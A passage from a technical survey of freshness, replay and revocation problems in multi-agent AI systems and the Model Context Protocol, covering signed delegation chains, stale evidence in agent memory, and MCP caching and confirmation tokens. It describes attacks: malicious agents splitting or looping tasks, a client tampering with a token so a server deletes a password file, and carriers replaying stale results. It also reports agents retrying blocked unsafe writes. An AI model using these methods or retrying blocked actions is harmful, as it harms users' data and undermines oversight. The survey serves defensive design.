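where H(mᵢ₋₁) is a digest of the previous message. Each agent forwards all the signed messages so far. The next agent goes through these checks:

1. It checks the signature on the latest message, or optionally all the signatures and digests.
2. It checks that the message names it as the receiver, and that both it and the sender are on the user's list.
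3. It compares the task identifier, deadline and list with those in the user's signed message, so no agent can extend the deadline on the way.
4. It checks that the deadline has not passed, that the timestamp is recent, and that the step number matches the message's position.
5. It refuses the message if it has already accepted the pair (ID, i). Otherwise it records the pair.

Laws and colleagues prove a lemma that an honest agent executes at most one step for each pair (ID, i). The agent accepts a pair only if its record doesn't already contain it, and it deletes the pair only after the deadline, when check 4 would refuse any copy. The record must therefore survive restarts and last as long as the task, but it needs only one short entry per step. A crash can still lose a step, as it can with a replay cache, so the lemma doesn't guarantee that every step is executed.

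During the task, the receiving agent strictly checks the deadline against the current time. The auditor, who may examine the messages much later, compares the deadline with the signed timestamps, so the audit gives the same result on any day. This approach depends on the agents' own timestamps, which the next agent checks against its own clock.

The lemma covers each agent separately. Suppose a malicious agent at step 4 signs one message that gives the remaining work to agent F and another that gives it to agent G. Each message names its receiver, so the agent needs two, and it can sign both with its own key. Neither F nor G has seen step 4 of this task before, so both accept. Each executes the step once, so the system does the work twice. If the work is a refund, the customer may be paid twice.

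If both branches finish, the user gets two results for one task and can send both sets of messages to the auditor. Together, the sets contain two different messages with the same task identifier, step number and sender. This proves that the sender is malicious, since an honest agent signs only one message per step. If one branch disappears, the auditor can ask all the allowed agents for the messages they received. Either way, the auditor detects the duplicate only after F and G have acted. To prevent it, F and G would need a shared register in which only one agent could claim the step. Every agent would then depend on that register, and the design is meant to avoid such central points. For refunds, B can still enforce its rule of one payment per return.

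Laws and colleagues tested 13 attacks on teams of four agents. On average, their auditor included the malicious agent among its suspects 98% of the time, but none of the attacks was a replay or a split task of this kind, so protection against those rests on the proofs. In one of the tested attacks, a malicious agent keeps asking others to send the work back to it. Each round has new step numbers, so every message passes the check against the record of steps. With GPT-6.1 Sol as the model, this multiplied the number of handovers by about 12, and only the deadline is certain to end it. The signatures add milliseconds, while an ordinary task took about 45 seconds.

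### Taking a permission back

The deadline in this protocol and the expiry times in Ghosh's both limit how long a permission lasts if nobody withdraws it. Canceling one early is much harder. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) notes that revocation is extremely hard, or even impossible, if the receiver checks everything offline. The receiver then has only the message and the signer's public key, and neither changes when Alice withdraws the permission. Unless B receives notice of the revocation, the permission stays usable until it expires.

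*Short-lived credentials* expire without being revoked. The same proposal suggests tokens that last about five minutes and that agents must refresh, and *AIP* prefers tokens that last under an hour to a revocation system. Alice approves the task once, and a service renews the credential while her approval stands. To cancel, she tells the service. A three-day task needs 864 five-minute credentials, or 72 one-hour ones. In a chain whose links contain digests of their parents, renewing the top link changes its digest, so the agents below it have to replace their links too. A three-link chain of five-minute credentials therefore needs 2,592 signatures over the three days. Signing them takes little computation, but every issuer has to be reachable throughout the task.

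A *revocation list* lets credentials last longer. The issuer regularly publishes a signed list of the credentials it has cancelled, and B checks every link against its latest copy. If Alice's link is on the list, the links below it also fail, a rule that *Agent Control Protocol* makes explicit. The agents don't have to renew anything, but the list has to keep each entry until the credential would have expired. The list also needs an expiry time to limit the freeze attack from Section 2.

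With an *online check*, B asks a status service about each link immediately before it acts. *AgentCap* (2026), which controls what agents may do at runtime, checks every link for revocation each time without reusing earlier results. It compares each link's scope with a copy of the parent's limits saved at delegation, so only the revocation check depends on current state. The check takes longer as the chain grows. Three links at 20 milliseconds per query add 60 milliseconds if B sends the queries one after another. The service's reply must also include a nonce from B, or a carrier could replay an old "still valid" reply.

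*ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) checks a client's permission and the server's state together when a tool call executes. A client may have a valid token to update ticket T-17 under OAuth, a common standard for giving programs limited access to a service. But before the call arrives, the provider may have replaced the server's software with an older, vulnerable version. For risky calls, a verifier therefore examines the software, and an issuer combines the result with the client's access rights in a *lease*. This short-lived permission lets one client perform one operation, within set limits, on that software. A gate checks the lease just before the tool runs. Agents get a new lease for each protected call instead of renewing one during a task, although the examination of the software may be reused for a short time.

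How recent an examination must be depends on how quickly the server can change. When the gate accepted examinations up to 50 milliseconds old, it blocked every test case in which the server changed between the examination and the call. At 500 milliseconds it blocked 60% of these cases, and at 5 seconds it blocked none. These rates depend on the delays that Ding and colleagues built into their tests. The scheme raised the 95th-percentile response time from 12.2 to 15.3 milliseconds in a local simulation, which leaves out the time that real hardware evidence would add. In another test, when they removed the requirement that the caller prove possession of the key named in the lease, 20 of 190 attacks succeeded, all with copied tokens or leases.

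A lease shows that the server is in the expected state, but it doesn't show whether Alice still approves. The gate checks the access token's issuer, subject, audience and target, and none of these changes when she withdraws her approval. The issuer could ask a status service before it creates each lease, and the table is based on the assumption that it does.

| Method | How long a cancelled permission can still work | Cost to a three-day task | If the issuer or status service is unreachable |
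|---|---|---|---|
| Three-day credential alone | Up to three days | None | Work continues |
| Five-minute credential | Up to five minutes | 864 renewals per link | Work stops within five minutes |
| Three-day credential and a list that expires hourly | Up to one hour | B fetches at least 72 lists | Work continues until B's list expires |
| Online check | About as long as the check takes | One query per link for each action | B refuses to act |
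| Lease for each call | Until the lease expires | One lease for each protected call | Protected calls stop |

Clock skew adds a little to the figures that depend on an expiry time. No method helps B if news of Alice's cancellation can't reach it, so an offline agent has to rely on an earlier decision. It is reasonable to give such an agent a three-day permission to read documents and draft requests, and to hold payments until B can check with the issuer. Ding and colleagues similarly let low-risk reads go through on the ordinary token if the server's policy allows.

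Even a prompt cancellation can come too late for work already under way. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that has queued a message and made a reservation with a provider. The controller cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the program exit, but a remote worker can still take the message from the queue and complete the action. In the refund example, B could pay at 14:20 even though everything Alice can see stopped at 14:15.

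Their solution gives Alice's authority a version number. When she cancels, the issuer moves to the next number and grants nothing more under the old one. Each service that could still carry out an action then installs a *fence*, which blocks further requests under the old number, and reports what it had already accepted. A coordinator combines the reports and accounts for messages in transit between services. If a service can't supply the evidence, the result is "indeterminate", and a timeout never counts as success. An agent that also works for Bob can continue only after explicitly switching to Bob's authority.

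In their tests, which used no real providers, the late action went through in two runs with cancellation alone and in one that changed the version number without installing a fence. It failed in both runs that changed the version number and installed a fence. The fence has to be at the service that performs the action, such as the bank in the refund example, and it can't reverse a payment the bank has already made.

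## How an old but genuine result misleads a long-running agent

Withdrawing a permission stops an agent from doing what Alice no longer wants, but an agent with a valid permission can still do damage by acting on a fact that is no longer true. The agent normally checks a signed result once, when it arrives, and may use it hours later.

### From a signed message to an undated note

Suppose an agent spends a day deleting a company's old data sets. It is allowed to delete any set that no program uses, and it checks this with a catalogue service that returns signed results.

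| Time | What happens | What the agent can check |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The agent asks about data set 312. The service signs "version 17, no program uses it", together with the agent's nonce and a digest of the request | Signature, nonce, digest and timestamp are all correct, and the statement is true |
| 09:01 | The agent's software copies the text into the model's *context*, the text that the model reads at each step | The context holds the words without the signature |
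| 12:30 | The context is nearly full, so the model replaces the morning's results with a summary that includes "312 is unused" | The summary has no date, and the service never signed it |
| 14:00 | An analyst's monthly report starts using data set 312 | Only the catalogue records the change |
| 17:00 | The agent reads its summary and deletes data set 312 | No message arrives, so no check runs |

The replay cache and the acceptance window worked correctly at 09:00, and no carrier held back any messages. The agent took the old result from its own memory when it made the 17:00 decision.

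If the agent had kept the original message, it could have rechecked the timestamp at 17:00 and rejected the result under a five-minute window. But if the agent had asked at 16:58 and the report had started using the data set at 16:59, the reply would still have passed every check.

Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, divide the age of evidence into two parts. The freshness gap runs from the last verification of the fact to the agent's decision, and the execution gap runs from the decision to the action. If the fact changes at a constant average rate λ, the probability that it still holds when the agent acts is

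P = e^(−λ · freshness gap) × e^(−λ · execution gap)

Nonces and acceptance windows can shrink only the freshness gap. Even if that gap is zero, P can't exceed e^(−λ · execution gap), which Merimi and colleagues call the freshness ceiling.

Suppose a program starts using any given idle data set once every 30 days on average. After eight hours, 1.1% of the idle sets are in use again. An agent that deletes 1,000 of them at 17:00 based on results from 09:00 destroys about 11 that are back in use. Requiring results to be seconds old on arrival, instead of up to five minutes old, would save about a tenth of one data set. This estimate assumes a steady rate, but real changes often cluster, for example at the end of the month.

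### What agents do when time has passed

Researchers have tested whether agents notice this kind of change. In the experiments below, the tool results and users' remarks are genuine when the agent receives them and become misleading when circumstances change, without anyone forging, altering or replaying a message.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, built a dataset called TicToc to test whether an agent calls a tool again when enough time has passed. It has 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios, from stock prices to lists of UN members. Each ends with a question that the agent can answer from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again. They made three versions of every conversation, with a short, medium or long pause before the last question, and asked at least five people which response they preferred. They kept the 3,016 versions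 where people clearly preferred one response.

The score averages two rates: how often a model calls the tool when people want a new call, and how often it refrains when they don't. Guessing gives 50%. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. The newest models included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Timestamps made most models call tools more often, even when people saw no need for a new call. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the pauses were of similar length, so they may have been estimating elapsed time from the number of messages. The score measures agreement with people's preferences, so it doesn't show how often the old result was wrong.

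Some newer models recognise that a date has passed but still answer as if it were in the future. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that have a clock tool on synthetic Chinese conversations. In these, a user books an appointment, such as a health check on 6 May, and returns on 5 June to ask how to plan the evening. In 342 of 346 replies from four models, the model's written reasoning noted that the date had passed. Yet 120 replies treated the appointment as still to come, including 116 in which the reasoning had noted the date correctly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made this mistake in 58 of 87 replies, and its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in none of 84.

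In those tests the date alone gives the change away. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, studied changes that the agent has to infer. In one of their examples, a user mentions cycling to work every day and months later asks for advice about a broken leg. The user never says that the cycling has stopped. The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, buried in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with three questions about each:

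- A direct question asks whether the old fact still holds.
- A loaded question takes the old fact for granted, for example by asking for a bicycle maintenance plan.
- An open request mentions neither fact but depends on the new one, such as a request for a commuting plan.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest overall, at 55.2%, and GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. When the new remark concerned the same fact as the old one, such as the user's home city, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 92% of the direct questions correctly but only 30% of the loaded ones. When it had to work out a consequence of the new remark, as with the broken leg, it answered 69% of the direct questions and 14% of the loaded ones correctly. An instruction such as "delete the unused data sets, including 312" is loaded in the same way, because it assumes that 312 is unused.

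Having the newer fact in memory doesn't ensure that an agent uses it. Chao and colleagues found that LightMem, a memory system running on GPT-4o-mini, retrieved the new evidence 77.5% of the time for direct and loaded questions, but even then it failed 99% of the loaded ones. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents retrieved the correct latest value in 55 difficult episodes and acted on it in 30. Memory can even make an agent perform worse. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) changes what an agent's commands do partway through a task and counts calls to commands that no longer work. Claude Sonnet 5 made 2.33 such calls per task and Gemini 3.5 Flash made 0.93. Adding a memory cut the number for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 0.44, but raised it for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2.38 to 2.76.

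Chao and colleagues also built a prototype that handles conflicts by comparing new evidence, when it arrives, with related memories and marking each old memory as current, out of date, replaced or unresolved. GPT-4o-mini scored 68% with the prototype and 8.7% without it. Most of the gain came from the direct and loaded questions. On open requests, which are closest to an agent's ordinary work, the prototype scored 32% and 43% for the two kinds of change, below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 71% and 55%.

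### A change between the check and the action

Programmers have long called a version of this problem *time of check to time of use*, or TOCTOU. A program checks a condition, somebody changes it, and the program acts as though the check were still valid.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for such openings in TOCTOU-Bench, a set of 66 banking, messaging, travel and office tasks that each need at least two tool calls. They read through the correct sequence of calls for each task and judged that 56 tasks had an opening, because an early call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call relied on it. They tested three defences, with GPT-4o as the only agent model:

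- *Rewriting the user's request* to discourage risky plans reduced the number of plans with an opening from 55 to 53.
- *A monitor* that looked for risky pairs of tool calls detected only 14% of the openings in the agent's own plans.
- *Merging two calls into one tool* cut the average gap between them from 1.7 seconds to 0.07 seconds in the messaging tasks, because the model no longer had to read the first result before making the second call.

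All three together lowered the share of executed runs with an opening from 12% to 8%. These figures count openings, whether or not they led to damage. The merged tool makes an accidental change during the gap much less likely, but it doesn't close the gap completely. A tool that looked up data set 312 and deleted it in one call would have found the analyst's report, because it would have done the lookup at 17:00.

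Waiting for human approval can make the gap much longer. According to *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, shows the approver the state at the time the model requests a write. Once the write is approved, LangChain carries it out without checking the state again. If a manager sees "312 is unused" at noon and approves the write at 16:00, the approval is real but relies on a fact that stopped being true at 14:00.

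A language model's approvals also age. *Approved Too Late* (2026) measures their age in control cycles, rounded up. If a system acts every two seconds and the model takes seven seconds to approve an action, the approval is four cycles old when the system carries out the action.

### Checks at the moment of use

An agent or the service it calls can test old evidence in several ways just before acting.

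| Check | Applied to data set 312 | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Read again | Ask the catalogue at 17:00, then delete | A program that starts using the set between the reply and the deletion |
| Compare a version number | Delete only if the catalogue entry is still version 17 | Changes recorded outside that entry |
| Test the condition inside the write | Delete only if no program uses the set, in one step | Conditions that nobody wrote down |
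| Limit the age of the oldest evidence | Refuse any result more than 40 minutes old | Changes within the last 40 minutes |
| Refuse evidence older than the last known change | After news at 14:00 that usage has changed, refuse the 09:00 result | Changes the agent hasn't heard about |
| Compare a digest | Check that the stored data matches the digest in the result | Anything other than the content, including who uses it |

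Ghosh recommends the last three to receivers of Proof-Carrying Messages. The age limit applies to the *oldest* record behind a claim, because a sender can always attach a newer one. If an agent supports "the tests passed" with the 09:00 result and a harmless file read from 14:59, a limit on the newest record would let the claim through. The receiver calculates the age by subtracting the time of the oldest record from the time of the message. The signing service sets both times, so the receiver's clock doesn't affect the calculation.

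To reject evidence older than the last change, the receiver needs to know when that change happened. A release agent, for example, knows when it received the latest commit and can reject any earlier test result. For a file, a digest is the most reliable check because the receiver can compare it with the bytes it holds, however old the result is.

The freshness formula can help set an age limit for evidence. To keep the risk that a fact has changed no higher than p, the agent can use evidence up to −ln(1 − p) / λ old, where λ is the average rate of change. For example, if an idle data set comes into use once every 30 days on average, a risk of one in a thousand allows evidence up to about 43 minutes old. The limit is reliable only if the estimate of λ is accurate.

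### Changes that don't matter

A version check blocks the action after any change to the entry, even a harmless one. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by running 16 operations, such as deleting files, restarting jobs and granting roles, on a PostgreSQL database. In most trials, another program changed something between the agent's read and its write, but only some of these changes made the action unsafe. For example, an auditor's note and a failed validation both move a snapshot from version 17 to version 18, but only the failed validation makes the snapshot wrong to publish.

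The table gives the results of 3,520 scripted attempts for each method.

| Check | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Unsafe writes | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| Read again, then write separately | 0% | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| Nothing in the system has changed | 100% | 0% | 29.0% |
| This entry has the same version | 80% | 0% | 38.1% |
| The necessary condition still holds | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

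The last three methods do the check and the write in one step. A version check blocks every change to the entry and ignores all others, so the 80% depends on the benchmark's mix of cases. It would be lower in a system where most harmless changes happen elsewhere.

Rereading before the write did no better than no check because the researchers placed each change exactly between the check and the write. When changes arrived at random times, unsafe writes occurred in at most 0.2% of attempts with rereading. Rereading is therefore a reasonable defence against accidents, but not against an attacker who can time the change.

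The condition test let nearly twice as many actions complete as the version check did, but someone has to write down every condition that matters. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their written conditions left out, such as granting a role after the approval for it had expired. The condition test let all five through, while the version check stopped the three that changed the entry itself.

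Both methods missed the hazard that destroyed data set 312, among others. The database stored references to a file in a separate table, so adding a reference left the file's own entry at version 17 with a reference count of zero. Adding a search of the references table to the delete command prevented the deletion if the reference was already there. If another program was adding the reference at that moment, the search missed it, and the database deleted the file in all 100 trials. Making both programs take the same lock before touching either table fixed the problem and raised the median deletion time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

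A version check can also fail if the model supplies the version number. The four models in the main tests and a replication were small, with three to eight billion parameters. One of them, Phi-4-mini, gave a different version from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals. If the model has seen version 17 but writes 18, and a harmful change has just moved the entry to 18, the check passes. This led to unsafe writes in 14.7% of Phi-4-mini's decisions. The Qwen and Gemma models copied the number much more reliably, and their rate of unsafe writes was at most 1.1%. When the software around the model recorded the version at the time of the read and supplied it for the check, no model made unsafe writes of this kind.

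### Showing that nothing has happened since

A receiver that sees only the records a sender picks can't rule out a later failure, which is how ten outdated records passed Ghosh's checks. Ghosh has designed a fix for a later version of the protocol. Each record in an agent's session already contains a digest of the previous one. The signing service would also add to every message a *head* that identifies the last record in the session at the time of signing. A sender that relies on an old record would have to attach every record from that one to the head.

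Suppose record 40 of a coding agent's session is "tests passed", record 41 is a change to the code, and record 42 is "tests failed". The agent asks the service to sign a message that cites record 40, and the service names record 42 as the head.

- If the agent attaches only record 40, the attached records stop short of the head, and the receiver refuses the claim.
- If it attaches records 40 and 42, the digest in record 42 doesn't match record 40.
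- If it attaches all three, the receiver sees the failure.

Each record adds about a kilobyte, so a message that cites a result from a thousand records ago grows by about a megabyte. The sender also has to disclose everything its session has recorded since then, which may include work for other people.

The chain covers only one session. If a programmer changes the code on another computer, or another agent runs the tests and they fail, the coding agent's session has no record of it. Ghosh would therefore also have the testing service record an identifier for the exact code it tested, and have the receiver compare that identifier with the code it is about to merge. The chain wouldn't help the clean-up agent, because the analyst's report was never part of its session. Only the catalogue can confirm that nobody uses data set 312, and it has to do so when the agent deletes the set.

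### Telling the model or enforcing the limit in code

A developer can add each result's age to the model's context and let the model decide whether to use the result, or have the software around the model reject results that are too old.

When Cheng and colleagues stated the elapsed time next to each timestamp, most models did no better, and the few that improved gained at most four percentage points. A general reminder to be aware of the time had almost no effect. Detailed instructions with examples helped o3 and o4-mini but few other models. Additional training on part of the dataset greatly improved small open models.

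It works better if code compares the dates and gives the model the conclusion. In tests by Su and colleagues, putting the current date in the prompt cut the number of replies that treated a past appointment as upcoming from 71 to 28 in 118 matched pairs. Stating that the appointment date had passed cut it from 73 to 0 in 123 pairs. But 54% of the replies in that condition contained wording associated with a completed appointment, although nothing in the conversation showed whether the user had gone. A note that a result is out of date can likewise lead a model to guess what has replaced it.

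Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, compared notices with automatic repair. Each of their 40 tasks asked a question about a set of files. The agent read a file containing a false statement, and the test software then corrected the file without telling the agent, so an agent that relied on its earlier reading would answer incorrectly. The table shows how many questions each model answered correctly.

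| Help given to the model | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| A notice that the file has changed | 26 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| A tool that shows the old and new text, which the agent must use before answering | 36 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Software that repairs the context | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

Notices worked when they led the model to reread the file. After seeing a notice, GLM 5.2 was correct in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread the file and in 2 of the 8 where it didn't.

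Liu and colleagues' software, Concord, records the source and version of each tool result. When the source changes, Concord corrects small differences in the context. After a larger change, it removes the old text and makes the model read the source again. This approach also used fewer tokens than the notices. If a result is signed, the software should fetch a new one from the service instead of editing the old text, because the original signature doesn't cover the edited version. The prototype detects only changes made through its own editing tool, and the test covers only local files.

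Software can enforce an age limit without relying on the model's sense of time. It stores each signed result outside the model's context, with its source, version and time of signing, and gives the model a short identifier. The delete tool requires the identifier of the result that justifies the deletion, and the software rejects the call if that result is too old. Someone has to choose a limit for each kind of result, unless the service supplies one as a cache lifetime, which the next section covers.

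An agent may retry a call after it is rejected. Zheng and colleagues blocked actions that had become unsafe and counted how often the models tried them again. When the models learned only that the version had changed and got a possibly outdated copy of the entry, they repeated the action in 48.2% of cases. When they got the current entry instead, the rate was 26.6%. It fell to 5.2% when the message also said that a necessary condition had failed, and to 1.6% when the message named the condition. The check blocks the unsafe action whatever the message says, but a precise message reduces repeated attempts.

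Models are still useful for interpreting changes that no rule anticipates. Merimi and colleagues tested choices that later news might overturn, such as a restaurant for the evening. In one test, GPT-6.1 Sol received every news item published between each choice and its deadline for revision, about 128 per choice. All its final decisions were right, compared with 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 79% for Qwen3-235B. Without any news, every model's accuracy was 36%, the share of choices that didn't need to change. Merimi and colleagues also had a model write down, at the time of each choice, which events would overturn it. In a harder test, searching the news for those events found 92% of the important items.

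The clean-up agent could do the same by recording "don't delete if a program starts using 312" next to its summary and having the catalogue notify it when that happens. The notification may arrive too late, so the delete command should still check whether a program has started using 312.

Code works best for actions with a clear condition, such as a deletion, a payment or a software release, and is harder to apply to the model's own summaries. Concord would correct a tool result in the context, but not the summary that the model wrote from it at 12:30. *PACMI* (2026) records which memories, claims and decisions rest on which evidence. When newer evidence replaces an old item, it marks the records that depend on the old item as needing verification and ranks them lower in later searches, but a model may still read them. *EA-Graph* (2026), a memory for coding agents, is stricter: if any fact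 behind an answer is out of date, it refuses the query and names the sources that have changed. A clean-up agent with such a memory would have to query the catalogue about data set 312 again before using its summary, provided that the catalogue had reported the change.

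## What the Model Context Protocol guarantees

The Model Context Protocol connects AI applications to outside tools and data. The application runs a *client*, and the tool provider runs a *server*. A client can ask for a list of the server's tools, call one of them, or read a *resource*, such as a file or a database record. The client and server exchange short JSON messages over the web or between two programs on one computer. According to the protocol's blog, developers download the project's main software kits almost half a billion times a month.

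The current specification dates from 28 July 2026. In November, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) announced two releases a year. Before July, a client and a server opened a session with a handshake. Now each request contains everything the server needs, and any copy of the server can answer it without shared storage. That makes large services easier to run, but a developer who wants a tool to act on each request only once has to add a record that all the copies share.

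The table shows what the July specification provides for each freshness property.

| Message | Recency | Single acceptance | Binding | Currency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing signed | Left to the server |
| Tool result | Nothing | Nothing | Unsigned request identifier | Optional "last modified" note |
| List or resource content | Nothing | Not needed, as reading twice is harmless | Caches must match the request | Cache lifetime and change notifications |
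| Token for an unfinished request | Short expiry, recommended | Left to the server | User and request, recommended | Left to the server |

### Tool results

The Model Context Protocol's example tool result reports the current weather in New York as 72°F and partly cloudy. The message also contains the request's identifier, 2, and a flag showing that the call succeeded. It has no signature, nonce or timestamp. If a cache returned the same message next week, the client could not tell from its contents that it was old.

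The request identifier matches each response to its request, because a client may have several calls open at once. It isn't a security measure. Many clients number their requests 1, 2, 3, so another client of the same server probably has a request 2 as well, and a response that reaches the wrong client will seem to answer that client's own request. The software development kit vulnerability from Section 1, which could send a correct response to the wrong client, shows that responses can be misdirected without an attacker.

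Some content can include an optional `lastModified` timestamp, which gives the time the content last changed. If a file hasn't changed since May 2025, a reply from today and a reply from last year would both have that date. If somebody then edits the file, a stored reply still has the old date and looks like a correct reply about an unedited file. The client can use the timestamp to refuse the stored reply only if it has already seen a later date for that file.

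A gateway that forwards tool calls is one end of the encrypted connection, so, like the coding agent in Section 1, it can read, store and change the results. Adding a timestamp and a nonce to the results would expose accidental faults, such as a cache returning an old reply. Stopping a malicious gateway would also require a signature, because without one the gateway could write a new result with the right timestamp and nonce.

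A tool developer can add all of this without changing the protocol. A tool may declare an *output schema*, which describes the fields in its result, and the server's results must then conform to it. The test service's schema could require a signing time, the client's nonce, a digest of the arguments and a signature. The client software would send the nonce as an ordinary argument.

The client still has to compare the nonce with the one it sent, because checking the result against the schema shows only that a nonce is present. A client that checks only the schema repeats the mistake Sokolov found in Project Veraison. For older clients, a server should also repeat structured results as plain text, and the model may read that text instead of the signed fields. It is safer for the client software to generate the model's text from the fields it has checked.

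### Cache lifetimes

The July release added cache lifetimes. Under Model Context Protocol's *Caching*, a server must attach a field called `ttlMs`, a number of milliseconds, to its lists of tools, prompts and resources and to the content of a resource. Tool results don't have the field. A client should treat a response as fresh while

now < t_received + ttlMs

where t_received is the time at which the response arrived. The client reads both times from its own clock, so clock skew doesn't matter. The specification describes the lifetime as a hint, because the server may change the data before it ends.

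The clean-up agent from Section 6 needed an age limit for the catalogue's statement that nobody used data set 312. If the catalogue offers its entries as resources, its operator can suggest a limit in `ttlMs`. If the agent gets the statement from a tool call, the agent's developer has to choose the limit.

Counting a response's lifetime from its arrival ignores any time it has already spent in a cache. Suppose the test service offers its newest result for the release branch as a resource with a five-minute lifetime and lets shared caches store it.

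| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | A gateway fetches the result, "passed", and stores it |
| 09:01:00 | The tests fail |
| 09:04:59 | The release agent asks for the result, and the gateway returns its stored copy, which it may still treat as fresh |
| 09:09:00 | The agent still treats "passed" as fresh and publishes the broken version |
| 09:09:59 | The agent's copy becomes stale |

Everyone followed the rules, but the agent could use the result for almost ten minutes. If n shared caches stand between the server and the client, and each forwards the response unchanged, the last client can use it until its age reaches almost

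(n + 1) × ttlMs

Two gateways would therefore turn five minutes into nearly fifteen.

HTTP has a similar lifetime called `max-age`, but its caches also send an `Age` header with the number of seconds since the original server produced or last confirmed the response. The gateway in the example would send an age of 299 seconds, and the agent would keep the response for one more second. The Model Context Protocol's formula has no term for age. A gateway can achieve the same effect if, before forwarding a response, it reduces `ttlMs` by the time it has held the response.

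Neither method restrains a dishonest carrier, who can remove the `Age` header or leave `ttlMs` unchanged. A response that a carrier has held for a week starts a new five-minute lifetime when it arrives. Setting the lifetime to zero makes the client ask every time, but the carrier can give the same old response every time. If the server signed the time of production, t_signed, along with the content, the client could apply the rule

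now < t_signed + ttlMs

which limits the response's true age, apart from clock skew. The client would then need a reasonably accurate clock.

A carrier can also keep a stale response in use by blocking the connection, because the specification lets a client continue using it when the request to replace it fails. This is convenient for a list of tools during a short outage, but for a test result it permits the freeze attack from Section 2. The Update Framework prevents that attack by stopping when the signed file has expired. An agent should likewise stop when any resource that justifies a payment, a deletion or a release has expired.

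Servers can also notify clients of changes over a stream that the client must open. A client that receives a notification should immediately treat its stored copy as stale. Because the July release removed redelivery, a client can miss notifications while its stream is down, so it makes sense to refetch anything important after reconnecting.

The caching rules provide some binding between honest programs. A cache must not use a stored response for a request with a different method or different parameters, or share private responses between users with different access tokens. Long lists come in pages, and each page has its own lifetime. If the list changes between two fetches, a client can hold two fresh pages that together list a tool twice or omit one. A client that needs a consistent list should fetch it again from the first page.

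### Tokens for unfinished requests

When a server answers a call with questions, as Section 4 described, it usually adds a token called `requestState`, which holds whatever the server needs to continue. The client returns the token with the answers when it resends the call. A MAC suits this token because the server both creates and checks it, so only the server needs the key.

Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* sets these rules for the server:

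| Rule | Strength | What it secures |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the token as something an attacker controls | Must | Caution in general |
| Protect the token against changes and reject it if the check fails, whenever it affects permissions, access to resources or business logic | Must | Integrity |
| Include the user, and refuse the token from anybody else | Should | Binding |
| Include a short expiry time | Should | Recency |
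| Include the method and a digest of the request's main parameters, and refuse the token with any other request | Should | Binding |
| Keep a record on the server if the token may work only once | Must | Single acceptance |

*Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) shows what happens without the second rule. A server asks the user "Delete 3 files?" and stores the current step and the file names in an unprotected token. A malicious client changes step 1 to step 2 and replaces the file names with the name of the system's password file. The server then deletes that file as if the user had agreed.

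A protected token prevents this, but the confirmation can still take effect twice, even if the server follows all the recommendations and its token expires after ten minutes.

| Time | Event | Result of the server's checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Alice's agent asks the server to delete three report files. The server asks for confirmation and issues a token that expires at 10:10 | |
| 10:01 | Alice agrees, and the client sends the call again with her answer and the token | Integrity, user, expiry and request are correct, and the server deletes the files |
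| 10:01 | The connection breaks before the client gets the reply | |
| 10:04 | Another program writes this week's reports under the same three names | |
| 10:06 | The client reconnects and sends the call again | All four are still correct, and the server deletes the new reports |
| 10:11 | A carrier sends the 10:06 call again | The token has expired, and the server refuses |

The client was right to resend the lost request at 10:06, because the protocol requires it. The specification warns that its recommended checks limit where and for how long someone can replay a token but don't make it single-use. The checks compare the token with the key, the user, the clock and the request, so a second copy gives the same results until the token expires. The server has to remember the first use to detect the second.

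Körbächer advises servers to add a nonce or a redemption identifier to the token for destructive operations and to enforce at-most-once use. Saving the outcome with that value also solves the lost reply problem. At 10:06 the server would find the value and report that it deleted the files at 10:01, as it would with an idempotency key. A server that issues one such token a second, with a ten-minute expiry, needs to store only about 600 values, though all copies of the server have to share them.

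The server could instead store the state and put only a reference to it in the token, which Körbächer describes as an alternative for state that is large or sensitive. If the server deletes the stored state on first use, the reference stops working. The token can also include a digest of each file's content, which the server can check in the same step that deletes the file. This also protects Alice if the new reports appear before the first deletion, when the token is unused but her confirmation is out of date.

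The token doesn't cover Alice's answer, which the client adds afterwards. A malicious client can therefore send "yes" without asking her, or send "yes" with the same token after she has said no. The server can prevent this reuse by recording the token as used after either answer. To stop the client from answering without asking her, the server needs proof that the client can't produce, such as Alice's own signature on the question.

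A short expiry also limits how long people can take to answer, so a server may allow ten minutes for a payment and several hours for a harmless change.

### Proposals for signing messages

Three proposals would protect ordinary requests and results. Sharif's *MCPS* (2026), an Internet-Draft (a working document submitted to the IETF), describes a signed envelope. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, found neither message authentication nor replay protection in the protocol's December 2024 version and designed an extension called ATTESTMCP. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification for a program that sits between agents and servers, also includes a signed envelope.

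| | MCPS | ATTESTMCP | Microsoft's gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
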